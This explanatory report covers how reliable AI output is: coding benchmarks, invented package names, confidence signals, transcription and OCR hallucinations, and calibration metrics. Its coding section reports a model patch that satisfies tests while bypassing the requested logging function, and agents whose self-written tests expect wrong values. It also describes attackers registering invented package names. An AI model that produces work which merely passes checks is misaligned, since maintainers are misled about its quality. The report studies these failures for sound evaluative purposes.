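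One task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints every warning in a program. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program prints what it should, but a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line of each of these warnings. The maintainer ruled that this had to be fixed before the patch could be merged. The patch would still pass a test of the program's present behaviour, and it is hard to call the code false in any sense.

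In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version with larger tasks and more blockers. These are the results from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026):

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
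| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These percentages are scores, not merge rates. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the score. For Opus 5.5, that share is at least 45.5%.

Cognition sells a coding agent and ranks its own model, SWE-2, in this table. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version, so Cognition at least doesn't seem to have designed the harder tasks to favour its own model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also lists scores for the older version, but Epoch AI took them from Cognition and didn't run the tasks itself.

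Code that people have accepted can also be wrong. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged. Cognition's checks often found subtle mistakes in the merged code, including a security hole that it reported to the maintainers.

### Invented packages

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. These errors are easy to count because the registries list almost all existing packages.

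In a 2024 study of 16 models, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models and checked their 199,840 replies against the live package registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others, at 4.8%. None of the five beat GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, at 3.59%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, at 3.63%.

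The models' ranking depends on whether one counts invented package names or the replies that contain them. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names, at 5.0%, but the lowest share of replies containing one, at 2.2%. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and a reply without code can't contain an invented package name.

Small models do much worse than larger ones at naming real packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Greedy decoding lowered this to 19.3%, and giving the models retrieved information lowered it to 11.5%.

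Even this simple measurement is easy to get wrong. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have given the same eight models a rate of 32.3%. Churilov's earlier versions also overstated the rates, partly because a package and the module inside it can have different names (a programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml`). Studies also define invented packages differently. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, while Churilov checks whether it existed when the model named it.

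Most invented names differ from model to model, as expected from the argument about text prediction. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. But all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so checking one of these models against another would not expose those names.

Attackers can also exploit shared inventions by registering a malicious package under one of the names and waiting for people to install it. This still seems to be rare. About 1% of the invented names had become real packages within six months, and Churilov found one that contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

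Software can check package names against a registry while the model is still writing code. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes such a monitor to eliminate invented packages. This check can guarantee that a package exists, but not that it suits the task. If an attacker registers an invented name, the malicious package will also pass the check.

### Does confidence predict that code works?

If a model were less confident when its code was wrong, programmers would know which parts to review closely. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a signal in three models, including GPT-3.5. In one example, GPT-3.5 completed a line in a function for clearing jobs from a list. The line contained a known bug, but its tokens had an average probability of 91%. Completed lines with an average probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of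 the time.

The signal was weak but present, since only about 30% of all completed lines passed. The models' probabilities for single tokens were also accurate. When Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, gave the next token a certain probability, that token was correct about that often. Its training rewarded this accuracy on single tokens, which is different from predicting whether a whole line works.

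The average token probability is a poor guide to whether code is correct, because one doubtful token barely lowers it. Suppose a faulty function has 40 tokens, of which 39 have a probability of 0.99 and the one containing the mistake has 0.6. The average is 0.98. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.41, which reflects the doubtful token better, but the product also falls with length, so a correct program of 200 tokens at 0.99 each would get only 0.13.

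Spiess and colleagues found that neither measure did much better than stating the overall pass rate for every program, and they usually did worse. Asking the model to judge its own code helped only in some settings. Adjusting the numbers using known test results reduced the squared error by up to 15% compared with stating the pass rate. But when the researchers fitted an adjustment on completed lines and applied it to whole functions, the error was more than twice that of stating the pass rate.

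*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that average token confidence was typically above 0.90 for both passing and failing programs. On a set of short Python problems, the two averages differed by around 0.01, and for two models, CodeLlama and QwenCoder, the failing programs had the higher average. Choosing the more confident of two programs from these models would probably not help to find a correct one. The paper goes further and concludes that these models are most confident precisely when they are wrong, but a difference between averages doesn't show that.

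*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty. Estimates that needed only a single pass through the model correlated weakly with correctness, and small models' own statements of confidence were unreliable.

The models named in these studies are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so newer models may predict more accurately when their code is likely to fail. Still, relying on token probabilities would be unwise when one can run the code.

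### Code that an agent runs and repairs

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. If an agent writes the faulty median function and runs it on [1, 2, 3, 4], it gets 3, which is not the median, and may then correct the code. Running the code is a check that plain generation lacks, and it is one of the live routes that Reynolds describes.

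But the expected value of 2.5 still has to come from the user's request or from the model. If the model misinterprets the request and treats the upper middle value as the median, it may write a test that expects 3, and the faulty function will pass. FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code and requires them to fail. This catches tests that check nothing, but a test that expects the wrong value could still meet this requirement.

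Running the code can also miss the most dangerous invented packages. The agent gets an error when it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the malicious code runs.

With enough checking, agents can produce large programs that work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The rebuilt program must produce the same output as the original, including on hidden tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 56% of the tasks. It rebuilt one toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours. Memory of the original code may have helped, since the programs are open source.

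Failed attempts in MirrorCode typically passed 90% or more of the tests. A developer who saw only that percentage might think the program was nearly finished, although it would give wrong output on up to a tenth of the tested cases.

An agent can run its code and discard what fails, so the statement that language models generate text without checking it is true of code written in one pass but misleading about an agent's finished work. An agent's results on FrontierCode or MirrorCode measure the model and the checks together, which makes them weak evidence of how often prediction alone produces correct code. Churilov's rates of invented packages come from single replies, so they don't measure how many invented names would remain after an agent had tried to install them. To separate the effect of the model from that of the checks, a tester would have to give the same model the same tasks with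 and without the ability to run code.

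## Accuracy of transcription from speech and images

A transcript is correct if it matches the words in the recording or scanned page. The input contains all of those words, so the model needs no stored facts about the subject and doesn't have to interpret what the user wanted. This makes transcription the cleanest test of whether a model's output depends on the facts, because the relevant facts are the spoken or printed words, and a tester can change them and run the model again.

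### Counting errors in words and characters

The word error rate counts word edits relative to the length of the reference transcript, after software has lined up the two texts in the way that needs the fewest edits. The character error rate (CER) does the same with characters:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S_c + D_c + I_c}{N_c}$$

Here $S_c$, $D_c$ and $I_c$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and $N_c$ is the number of characters in the reference.

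Suppose that a doctor dictates "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", which has 7 words and 41 characters, counting spaces. Two systems each make one mistake:

| Output | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| the patient is not allergic to penicilin | 1/7 = 14.3% | 1/41 = 2.4% |
| the patient is now allergic to penicillin | 1/7 = 14.3% | 1/41 = 2.4% |

The first mistake is a harmless misspelling. The second reverses the meaning, so a colleague who reads it would avoid a drug that is safe for the patient. Both rates are the same for the two outputs.

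Because insertions count as errors, either rate can exceed 100%. A system that outputs 20 wrong words for a sentence of 10 has a word error rate of 200%. If nobody speaks in the recording, the reference has no words and the rate is undefined, so testers need another measure for mistakes on silence or noise.

Testers also standardise both texts before comparing them. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) removes punctuation, capitalisation and fillers such as "um", and turns "zero" into "0". This keeps formatting differences from counting as errors, but it also means a system isn't penalised for omitting an "um", which a linguist or a court might want to keep.

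### Current error rates for speech

The ASR (automatic speech recognition) leaderboard covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026. Its main ranking orders systems by their average word error rate over several sets of short English recordings, including audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament.

A speech recogniser consists mainly of an encoder, which turns audio into a sequence of numerical representations, and a decoder, which turns these into text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) distinguishes three generations of recogniser by the amount of language modelling in the decoder. The oldest assigns characters to short slices of audio, usually with a method called CTC, and has no language model. The second, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, predicts each token from the audio and the preceding text, and so learns which words tend to follow one another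 in transcripts. The newest uses a language model already trained on a large body of text.

| System | Decoder | Average WER | Hours of audio transcribed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Token by token | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Pretrained language model | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Pretrained language model | 5.63% | 418 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
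| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Token by token | 7.44% | 146 |

The best systems got about one word in 18 wrong. Srivastav and colleagues found the lowest average error in systems that combine a Conformer, an encoder designed for audio, with a decoder built like a language model. The best CTC system ranked 34th but was much faster than the top systems.

The decoder can't fully explain the ranking, because Whisper also generates text token by token but did no better than the best CTC system, which uses a Conformer encoder. The systems also differ in size and training data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the benefit of a language model.

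Word error rates also vary widely between recordings, which an average of 5.4% does not show. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems on the clean audiobook recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard test set, and found error rates between 1.2% and 2.0%. On longer English recordings, which include interviews and whole earnings calls, the best average on the leaderboard was 7.3%. On noisy telephone calls, the rate can reach around 20%.

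### Text that nobody spoke

When a speech recogniser misrecognises a word, the output usually sounds something like the original. Recognisers also produce fluent text with no basis in the recording. Word error rate is least informative about these errors, because one invented sentence barely changes the average for an hour of speech.

The best-known figures come from a 2024 study of Whisper transcripts by Koenecke and colleagues. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained unsupported text, and that roughly 38% of those cases, or about 4 in every 1,000 transcripts, involved potentially harmful or misleading statements. Unsupported text was more common for recordings with long pauses.

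Pauses matter because Whisper often writes something when there is nothing to transcribe. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ran three sizes of the model on recordings of environmental and street noise without speech. They counted every clip for which any text remained after Whisper's own filter for silence:

| Whisper model | Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | Street sounds (UrbanSound8K) |
|---|---|---|
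| Small | 23.5% | 12.3% |
| Medium | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| Large-v3 | 44.3% | 76.1% |

The largest model did worst on both sets. Typical outputs were short acknowledgements, conversational fillers and the kind of phrase that ends subtitles. Whisper's filter may let so much through because it relies on the same decoder that writes the text.

The researchers reduced the problem by identifying a pattern of internal activity that distinguished clips with invented text from clips that Whisper correctly left blank, and removing that pattern whenever the filter flagged likely silence. On the environmental sounds, Large-v3's rate of invented text fell from 44.3% to 8.4%. But on a set of audiobook recordings used for tuning, the word error rate rose from 4.0% to 5.3%, and the system discarded 1.9% of the real speech.

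For recordings that do contain speech, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, measured two small open models that combine an audio encoder with a language model:

| Recordings | Qwen-2-Audio: WER | Invented text | Voxtral-3B: WER | Invented text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, English | 7.0% | 1.1% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
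| European Parliament, German | 13.1% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| Telephone calls, English | 20.9% | 20.6% | 18.7% | 15.8% |

These rates come from an automatic rule that flags an output if the word error rate plus a score for the difference in meaning exceeds 0.7. In a sample of parliamentary speech that people had checked, 98% of the flagged outputs were invented, but the rule flagged only 44% of all the invented outputs. If the same held for the English speeches, the true rate would be about 2.4% instead of 1.1%.

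The rule could instead overcount inventions in the telephone calls. If a caller says four words and the model gets three of them wrong, the word error rate alone is 0.75, and the rule flags an ordinary recognition failure as an invention. The rise from 1% to between 16% and 21% is large enough to matter, but some of it may come from ordinary recognition errors.

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the definition. Xie and colleagues, who work for the carmaker NIO and were promoting their own model, count an output as a hallucination only if it is more than 50% longer than the reference and shares no words with it. This rule will often miss an invented sentence that contains "the", because the reference probably contains it too. By this rule, none of the seven systems exceeded 0.014% on English recordings, some of which came from the same parliamentary collection, but some systems reached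 1.3% and 1.8% on conversations that switch between Chinese and English.

A looser rule can make the opposite mistake and count a small error as a hallucination. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) flagged outputs mainly when they shared no run of four words with the reference. One model transcribed "fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to luna" correctly except that it wrote "pay" instead of "paid". The rule flagged this output because every run of four words in the sentence includes the changed word.

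Across 10,058 recordings, the rule flagged 185 outputs from one recogniser and 116 from another. A language model acting as judge confirmed only 1 of the 185 and 8 of the 116 as fluent inventions. In one confirmed case, the recogniser transcribed "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" as "things about her that look like a diamond sword". Xie and colleagues would not count this case because most of the words match.

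### Why weak audio lets expectations take over

A language prior is what a model would expect a text to say without the audio or image. Suppose that a doctor says "the patient is now allergic to penicillin", and that from text alone "not" is ten times as likely as "now" in this position. The odds after the model has processed the sound are

$$\frac{P(\text{now} \mid \text{audio})}{P(\text{not} \mid \text{audio})} = \frac{P(\text{audio} \mid \text{now})}{P(\text{audio} \mid \text{not})} \times \frac{P(\text{now})}{P(\text{not})}$$

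In a clear recording, the sound might be 100 times as likely if the word was "now" as if it was "not". Multiplying by the prior odds of 1/10 gives 100 × 1/10, or 10 to 1 in favour of "now". On a bad telephone line, the sound might be only twice as likely, which gives odds of 2 × 1/10, or 1 to 5. The most probable transcript then contains "not", and it reads well. With no usable sound, the first factor is 1, so the odds stay at the prior 1 to 10.

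Most recognisers don't calculate the two factors separately, but a model whose probabilities fit its training data well should behave roughly this way. On a bad phone line, it would transcribe expected statements correctly but tend to get surprising ones wrong.

Internal measurements fit this account. Waldendorf and colleagues examined attention in Voxtral-3B, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. In one part of the network, attention moved along the recording in step with the words when the transcript was correct, but stayed near the beginning of the audio while the model wrote an invented one.

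Losing the audio doesn't by itself make a recogniser invent fluent text. Sayed and colleagues disabled the last block of the encoder in two recognisers, one a CTC system and the other with only a small text-predicting component. The output no longer matched the speech, but it was mostly garbled fragments or endless repetition. The judge found no fluent invention in the 354 outputs it classified, some of which came from other interventions. Fluent inventions plausibly need both a weak link to the audio and a decoder that can write good sentences without it.

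Training can also weaken the link between the transcript and the audio. When developers train an encoder and a language model together, the encoder may start to represent likely meanings at the expense of sounds. Xie and colleagues measured this shift in FireRedASR, a family of speech recognisers, but found hardly any in Voxtral. Their measures are indirect, so the shift is only a possible cause of invented text.

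A decoder that began as a general language model can also introduce other errors. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unintended translation, repetition, large deletions, and following a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

### Changing what the page says

Printed text allows a more direct test of the language prior. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the characters in an image without a large language model. Many organisations now use vision-language models instead, which attach an image encoder to a language model. If such a model is given an image of the misprint "prbolem", it may output "problem".

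Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, built a test called FaithC4 to find out how often this happens:

1. They took 1,455 passages of web text, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean, each short enough for one page.
2. They altered about 5% of the characters in three different ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Random substitution replaces every letter ("xkpmewqi"), and visual substitution uses similar-looking letters ("stsndord"). They left out scrambling for Chinese, which has no spaces between words.
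3. They rendered the original and each altered version as a sharp, fully legible page.
4. They gave the pages to 15 systems: eight general vision-language models, five specialised for OCR, and two traditional programs. The general models received an instruction to extract all the text, with no mention of misprints.
5. They compared each output with the altered text. A system that wrote "standard" where the page said "sdanartd" had made an error.

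These are the results for six of the systems on English pages. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| System | WER on unaltered pages | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word | Restored, as a share of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.31% | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR (traditional) | 0.55% | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
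| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.34% | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.22% | 3.00% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised) | 0.25% | 4.81% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.38% | 10.40% | 46% | 4.8% |

In the test by Lee and colleagues, an English page had about 44 scrambled words. Qwen3.5-4B restored roughly one of them every three pages, and olmOCR-2-7B restored slightly more than one per page. Lee and colleagues write that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites 27% of the altered words, but this overstates the result. Their four categories of error add up to 100% without counting the words the model copied correctly, so the 27% must be a share of the errors.

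The larger effect was on unaltered words. On a scrambled page, Qwen3.5-4B got about 12 of the 555 unaltered words wrong, compared with about 2 errors on a whole unaltered page. Gemini-3-Flash's errors on these words stayed close to 2. Rewriting in the strict sense therefore accounts for only a small part of Qwen3.5-4B's extra errors. Systems that restored more words also tended to make more mistakes elsewhere, so Lee and colleagues suspect a common cause, but they haven't identified it.

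### Why a low error rate on clean pages can't show this

On a clean page, the printed word is nearly always the one the context predicts, so a system that reads "problem" from the image and a system that guesses it from context give the same output. If the word is misprinted as "prbolem", only the system that reads the image transcribes it correctly. A test with misprinted words therefore measures tracking, which is whether the output changes when the input does.

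Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash each got 0.35% of the words wrong on unaltered English pages, but one transcribed the altered pages far more faithfully than the other. A buyer who compared only the error rates on unaltered pages would have no reason to prefer either model.

In a further experiment, the researchers highlighted one word on each page and asked a related model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read it. The model restored 20 of 409 scrambled words, but none of the words with random letters, which leave no recognisable word to restore. Eighteen of the 20 restored words had four to six letters, and none had more than seven. Attention to the highlighted word was higher in some parts of the network when the word was scrambled, so the model doesn't seem to have restored words because it ignored that part of the image. Nineteen of the 20 restorations came from the quarter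 of cases in which scrambling had changed the model's internal representation least.

Telling Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything helped only partly. The extra errors that scrambling caused fell from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points, but the error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Researchers can run a similar test on speech. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) proposes replacing the sound of a single word and measuring how far the probability of that word falls. If the probability hardly falls, the surrounding words were enough to predict the word, so a correct transcript of it is weak evidence that the model used the sound.

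The pages in FaithC4 are artificial, and few real documents have 44 scrambled words. But real documents do contain product codes, which, like random letters, can't be predicted from the rules of language. When Lee and colleagues asked models to find such codes in 150 real compliance documents, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 94%. Traditional OCR, followed by a separate language model that picked out the codes, scored 86% with Tesseract and 96% with docTR. The separate language model may have made the task easier, so the comparison doesn't measure reading alone.

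### Ancient Greek and Arabic books

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on scripts and texts that are less common in training data. They compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs, Tesseract and Kraken.

On real scans of old printed books, neither type of system was consistently better. In Greek, Kraken and the best vision-language model both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. In Arabic, the rates were 3.1% for Kraken, 10.5% for the best vision-language model and 24.6% for Tesseract. Kraken's training on similar books probably explains most of its lead.

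Altering the text separated the two types clearly. The researchers rendered pages with changed characters or changed word order, and compared the outputs with what the pages now said:

| Increase in median character error, in percentage points | Traditional programs | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greek, characters altered | 2.8 to 6.1 | 12.6 to 42.5 |
| Arabic, characters altered | 2.5 to 5.7 | 10.6 to 26.2 |
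| Greek, word order altered | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Arabic, word order altered | −0.4 to 0.0 | 0.0 to 1.7 |

Altering characters reduced the accuracy of every vision-language model more than that of any traditional program. Changing the order of intact words had little effect on any system, which suggests that the models depend more on familiar words than on familiar sentences.

Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that a model may also do badly on altered words because it has trouble processing unusual letter sequences, even if it doesn't replace them with expected ones. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to their output with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong but real Greek word, the image had contributed less than when the model confused similar letters, which is consistent with guessing from the language prior. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had contributed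 more. Two models can therefore make the same kind of mistake for different reasons, and a wrong but real word doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

### When the language prior repairs real damage

FaithC4 is biased against language priors in one respect, because it counts an error whenever a model restores an altered word, although in ordinary documents the expected word is usually right. If a stain covers two letters of "prob__m", a reader who fills in "problem" will nearly always be correct. A language prior could therefore cause some errors and still reduce the total number of errors.

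An archive of the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973–1985 gives this reply good support. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 18 system configurations on 175 pages, mostly typewritten, which survive as noisy black-and-white scans of microfilm:

| System | Median WER | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | 5.0% | 1.7% | 11.2% |
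| Gemma 4 | 9.4% | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Surya-OCR (specialised) | 11.4% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| docTR (traditional) | 25.2% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 29.6% | 11.9% | 20.9% |

On a page of 600 words, the difference between median error rates of 5% and 25% is about 120 wrong words. By comparison, olmOCR-2-7B restored only one word per page in FaithC4, where pages had far more misprints than normal. The vision-language models are clearly better for searching the archive or getting the gist of a report. Some of their advantage may come from better image processing rather than from the prior, since the study doesn't separate the two.

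Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median character error rate, but its mean was slightly higher than docTR's because it failed badly on a few pages. Some vision-language models left out large parts of a page, and others got stuck repeating a few tokens, often after a long row of dots.

The models also made damaging errors. In lists of names, some added people who weren't on the page, even where the print was clear, and others replaced one person or country with another. The models had instructions to mark unreadable text as illegible, but most of them wrote plausible words where no text was recoverable. These words differed from model to model, as one would expect if they came from the models' priors. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them, so we can't say how common they were.

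A prior helps least with names, dates and codes, because the surrounding text seldom determines them. These are also what a historian or a court most needs from such an archive. A false name barely raises the error rate, and readers have no reason to doubt it, whereas they can recognise a traditional program's garbled word as a mistake.

Correcting transcripts afterwards has a similar weakness, because a language model without access to the page can make the text more plausible but can't check it against the original. When Karamolegkou and colleagues had a model correct the Greek and Arabic transcripts this way, the transcripts from four of the seven Greek systems improved significantly, but those from six of the seven Arabic systems got worse.

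However, a strong language model can transcribe scrambled text without correcting it. Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled English words in FaithC4 and also did well on clean text. Scrambling raised its word error rate by 0.1 percentage points in English and by 1.3 in Korean.

Until models are that reliable in general, an archivist could run a vision-language model and a traditional program on the same page and check the names and numbers that differ. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining the two types of system because they seem to fail in different places. Comparing whole transcripts would be much less useful, because the archivist would have to check most of them. The two speech recognisers that Sayed and colleagues studied gave different transcripts for 67% of clean recordings.

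## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

An archivist with thousands of machine-made transcripts can't check every name in them. An estimated probability that each name is right would help the archivist decide which ones to check. The archivist can take these estimates at face value only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the names given 70% confidence are right.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer given with 70% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 70% was the wrong number. Calibration is also separate from accuracy, so a model that is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 30% confidence.

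### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three methods, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

- **Token probability.** The tester asks whether the claim is true or false and reads off the probability of the token "True". If it is 0.75, the confidence is 75%.
- **Repeated sampling.** The tester asks 100 times who directed the film. If 95 replies name Fincher, the confidence is 95%.
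- **Stated confidence.** The tester asks how confident the model is, and the model writes "75%".

Token probabilities work best when a single token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In an open answer, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings, and each has only part of the total probability of answering Paris. Repeated sampling avoids this problem if the tester groups the replies by meaning, usually using a second model, but it requires many runs per question. A stated percentage needs only one run and works with any model, including those whose developers don't disclose token probabilities. However, the model generates the percentage the same way as any other text.

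Different ways of obtaining a model's confidence can give very different calibration results. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and asked whether each of the four options was correct. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2 percentage points when they used the probability of the "true" token as the model's confidence. The gap was 46 points when the model stated a percentage, and 35 when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

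### Does the number express a belief?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean literally that the models have credences, or degrees of belief. They think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. For example, researchers have trained separate small networks to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and these networks do better than chance. The activity must therefore contain information about truth, but it might not function as a degree of belief.

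Even if models have credences, each of the three methods could fail to measure them. A stated percentage comes from a random draw, so the next draw might give a different one. Token probabilities apply to pieces of text rather than to the claims that credences are about, and people can word the same claim in many ways. How often an answer recurs across repeated samples depends on the temperature, which the tester chooses. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is the least arbitrary choice because developers typically use it in training, but they see no established reason why the frequencies should reveal a credence even at that temperature.

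This doubt matters much less to the archivist than to someone who wants to know whether a model reports its own uncertainty honestly. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence number for each answer and a grade for whether the answer was correct. In the same way, we can check how often it rains when a barometer reads low, even though a barometer has no beliefs.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

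Suppose that a model answers 200 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each group of answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here, the 60% group lies on the diagonal, but the 90% group lies 20 points below it, which indicates overconfidence. A point above the diagonal would indicate underconfidence.

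Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr| = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.70-0.90| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.10$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $N$ is the total number. The Brier score doesn't use groups. It averages the squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

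$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{70(0.1)^2 + 30(0.9)^2 + 60(0.4)^2 + 40(0.6)^2}{200} = 0.245$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose the model had instead attached 65% confidence to all 200 answers. Since 130 of the 200 are correct, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Both scores improve, although a constant 65% doesn't help identify which answers to trust. The original confidence levels helped somewhat, since the 90% group was right more often. Correcting them to 70% and 60% would preserve that distinction and give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.225, slightly better than the constant.

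To see why, take an answer that has a chance $q$ of being correct. The expected score for stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so stating the true chance always gives the best expected score. The second term remains even then, and is highest, at 0.25, when an answer has an even chance of being right. A perfectly calibrated model's expected Brier score therefore never exceeds 0.25, but it can be worse than that of a less well calibrated model that is right more often.

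Real models can come close to the constant forecast. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, one option in four is correct, so attaching 25% to every option would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the "true" token, the base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. Its confidence evidently did almost nothing to separate correct options from incorrect ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from Meta, had a similar ECE of 0.027 but a Brier score of 0.099. (AUROC measures this separation directly.)

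ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If the 60% group had 80 correct answers instead of 60, keeping the two groups separate would give an ECE of 0.20. Merging them would give an ECE of zero, because the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%. Most testers use about ten groups. Some give each group an equally wide range of confidence, and others give each group the same number of answers. Many testers check only the probability of the option the model chose. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds a class-wise version that checks the probabilities of all the options.

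### The first results, from 2022 and 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with a few example questions in the prompt. It got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

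For open questions, researchers had the model write an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. This was harder, because the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Results improved when the researchers first showed the model several of its other attempts at the same question.

The researchers also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. These seemed miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The training had apparently made the models overconfident, but their probabilities still indicated which answers were more likely to be correct.

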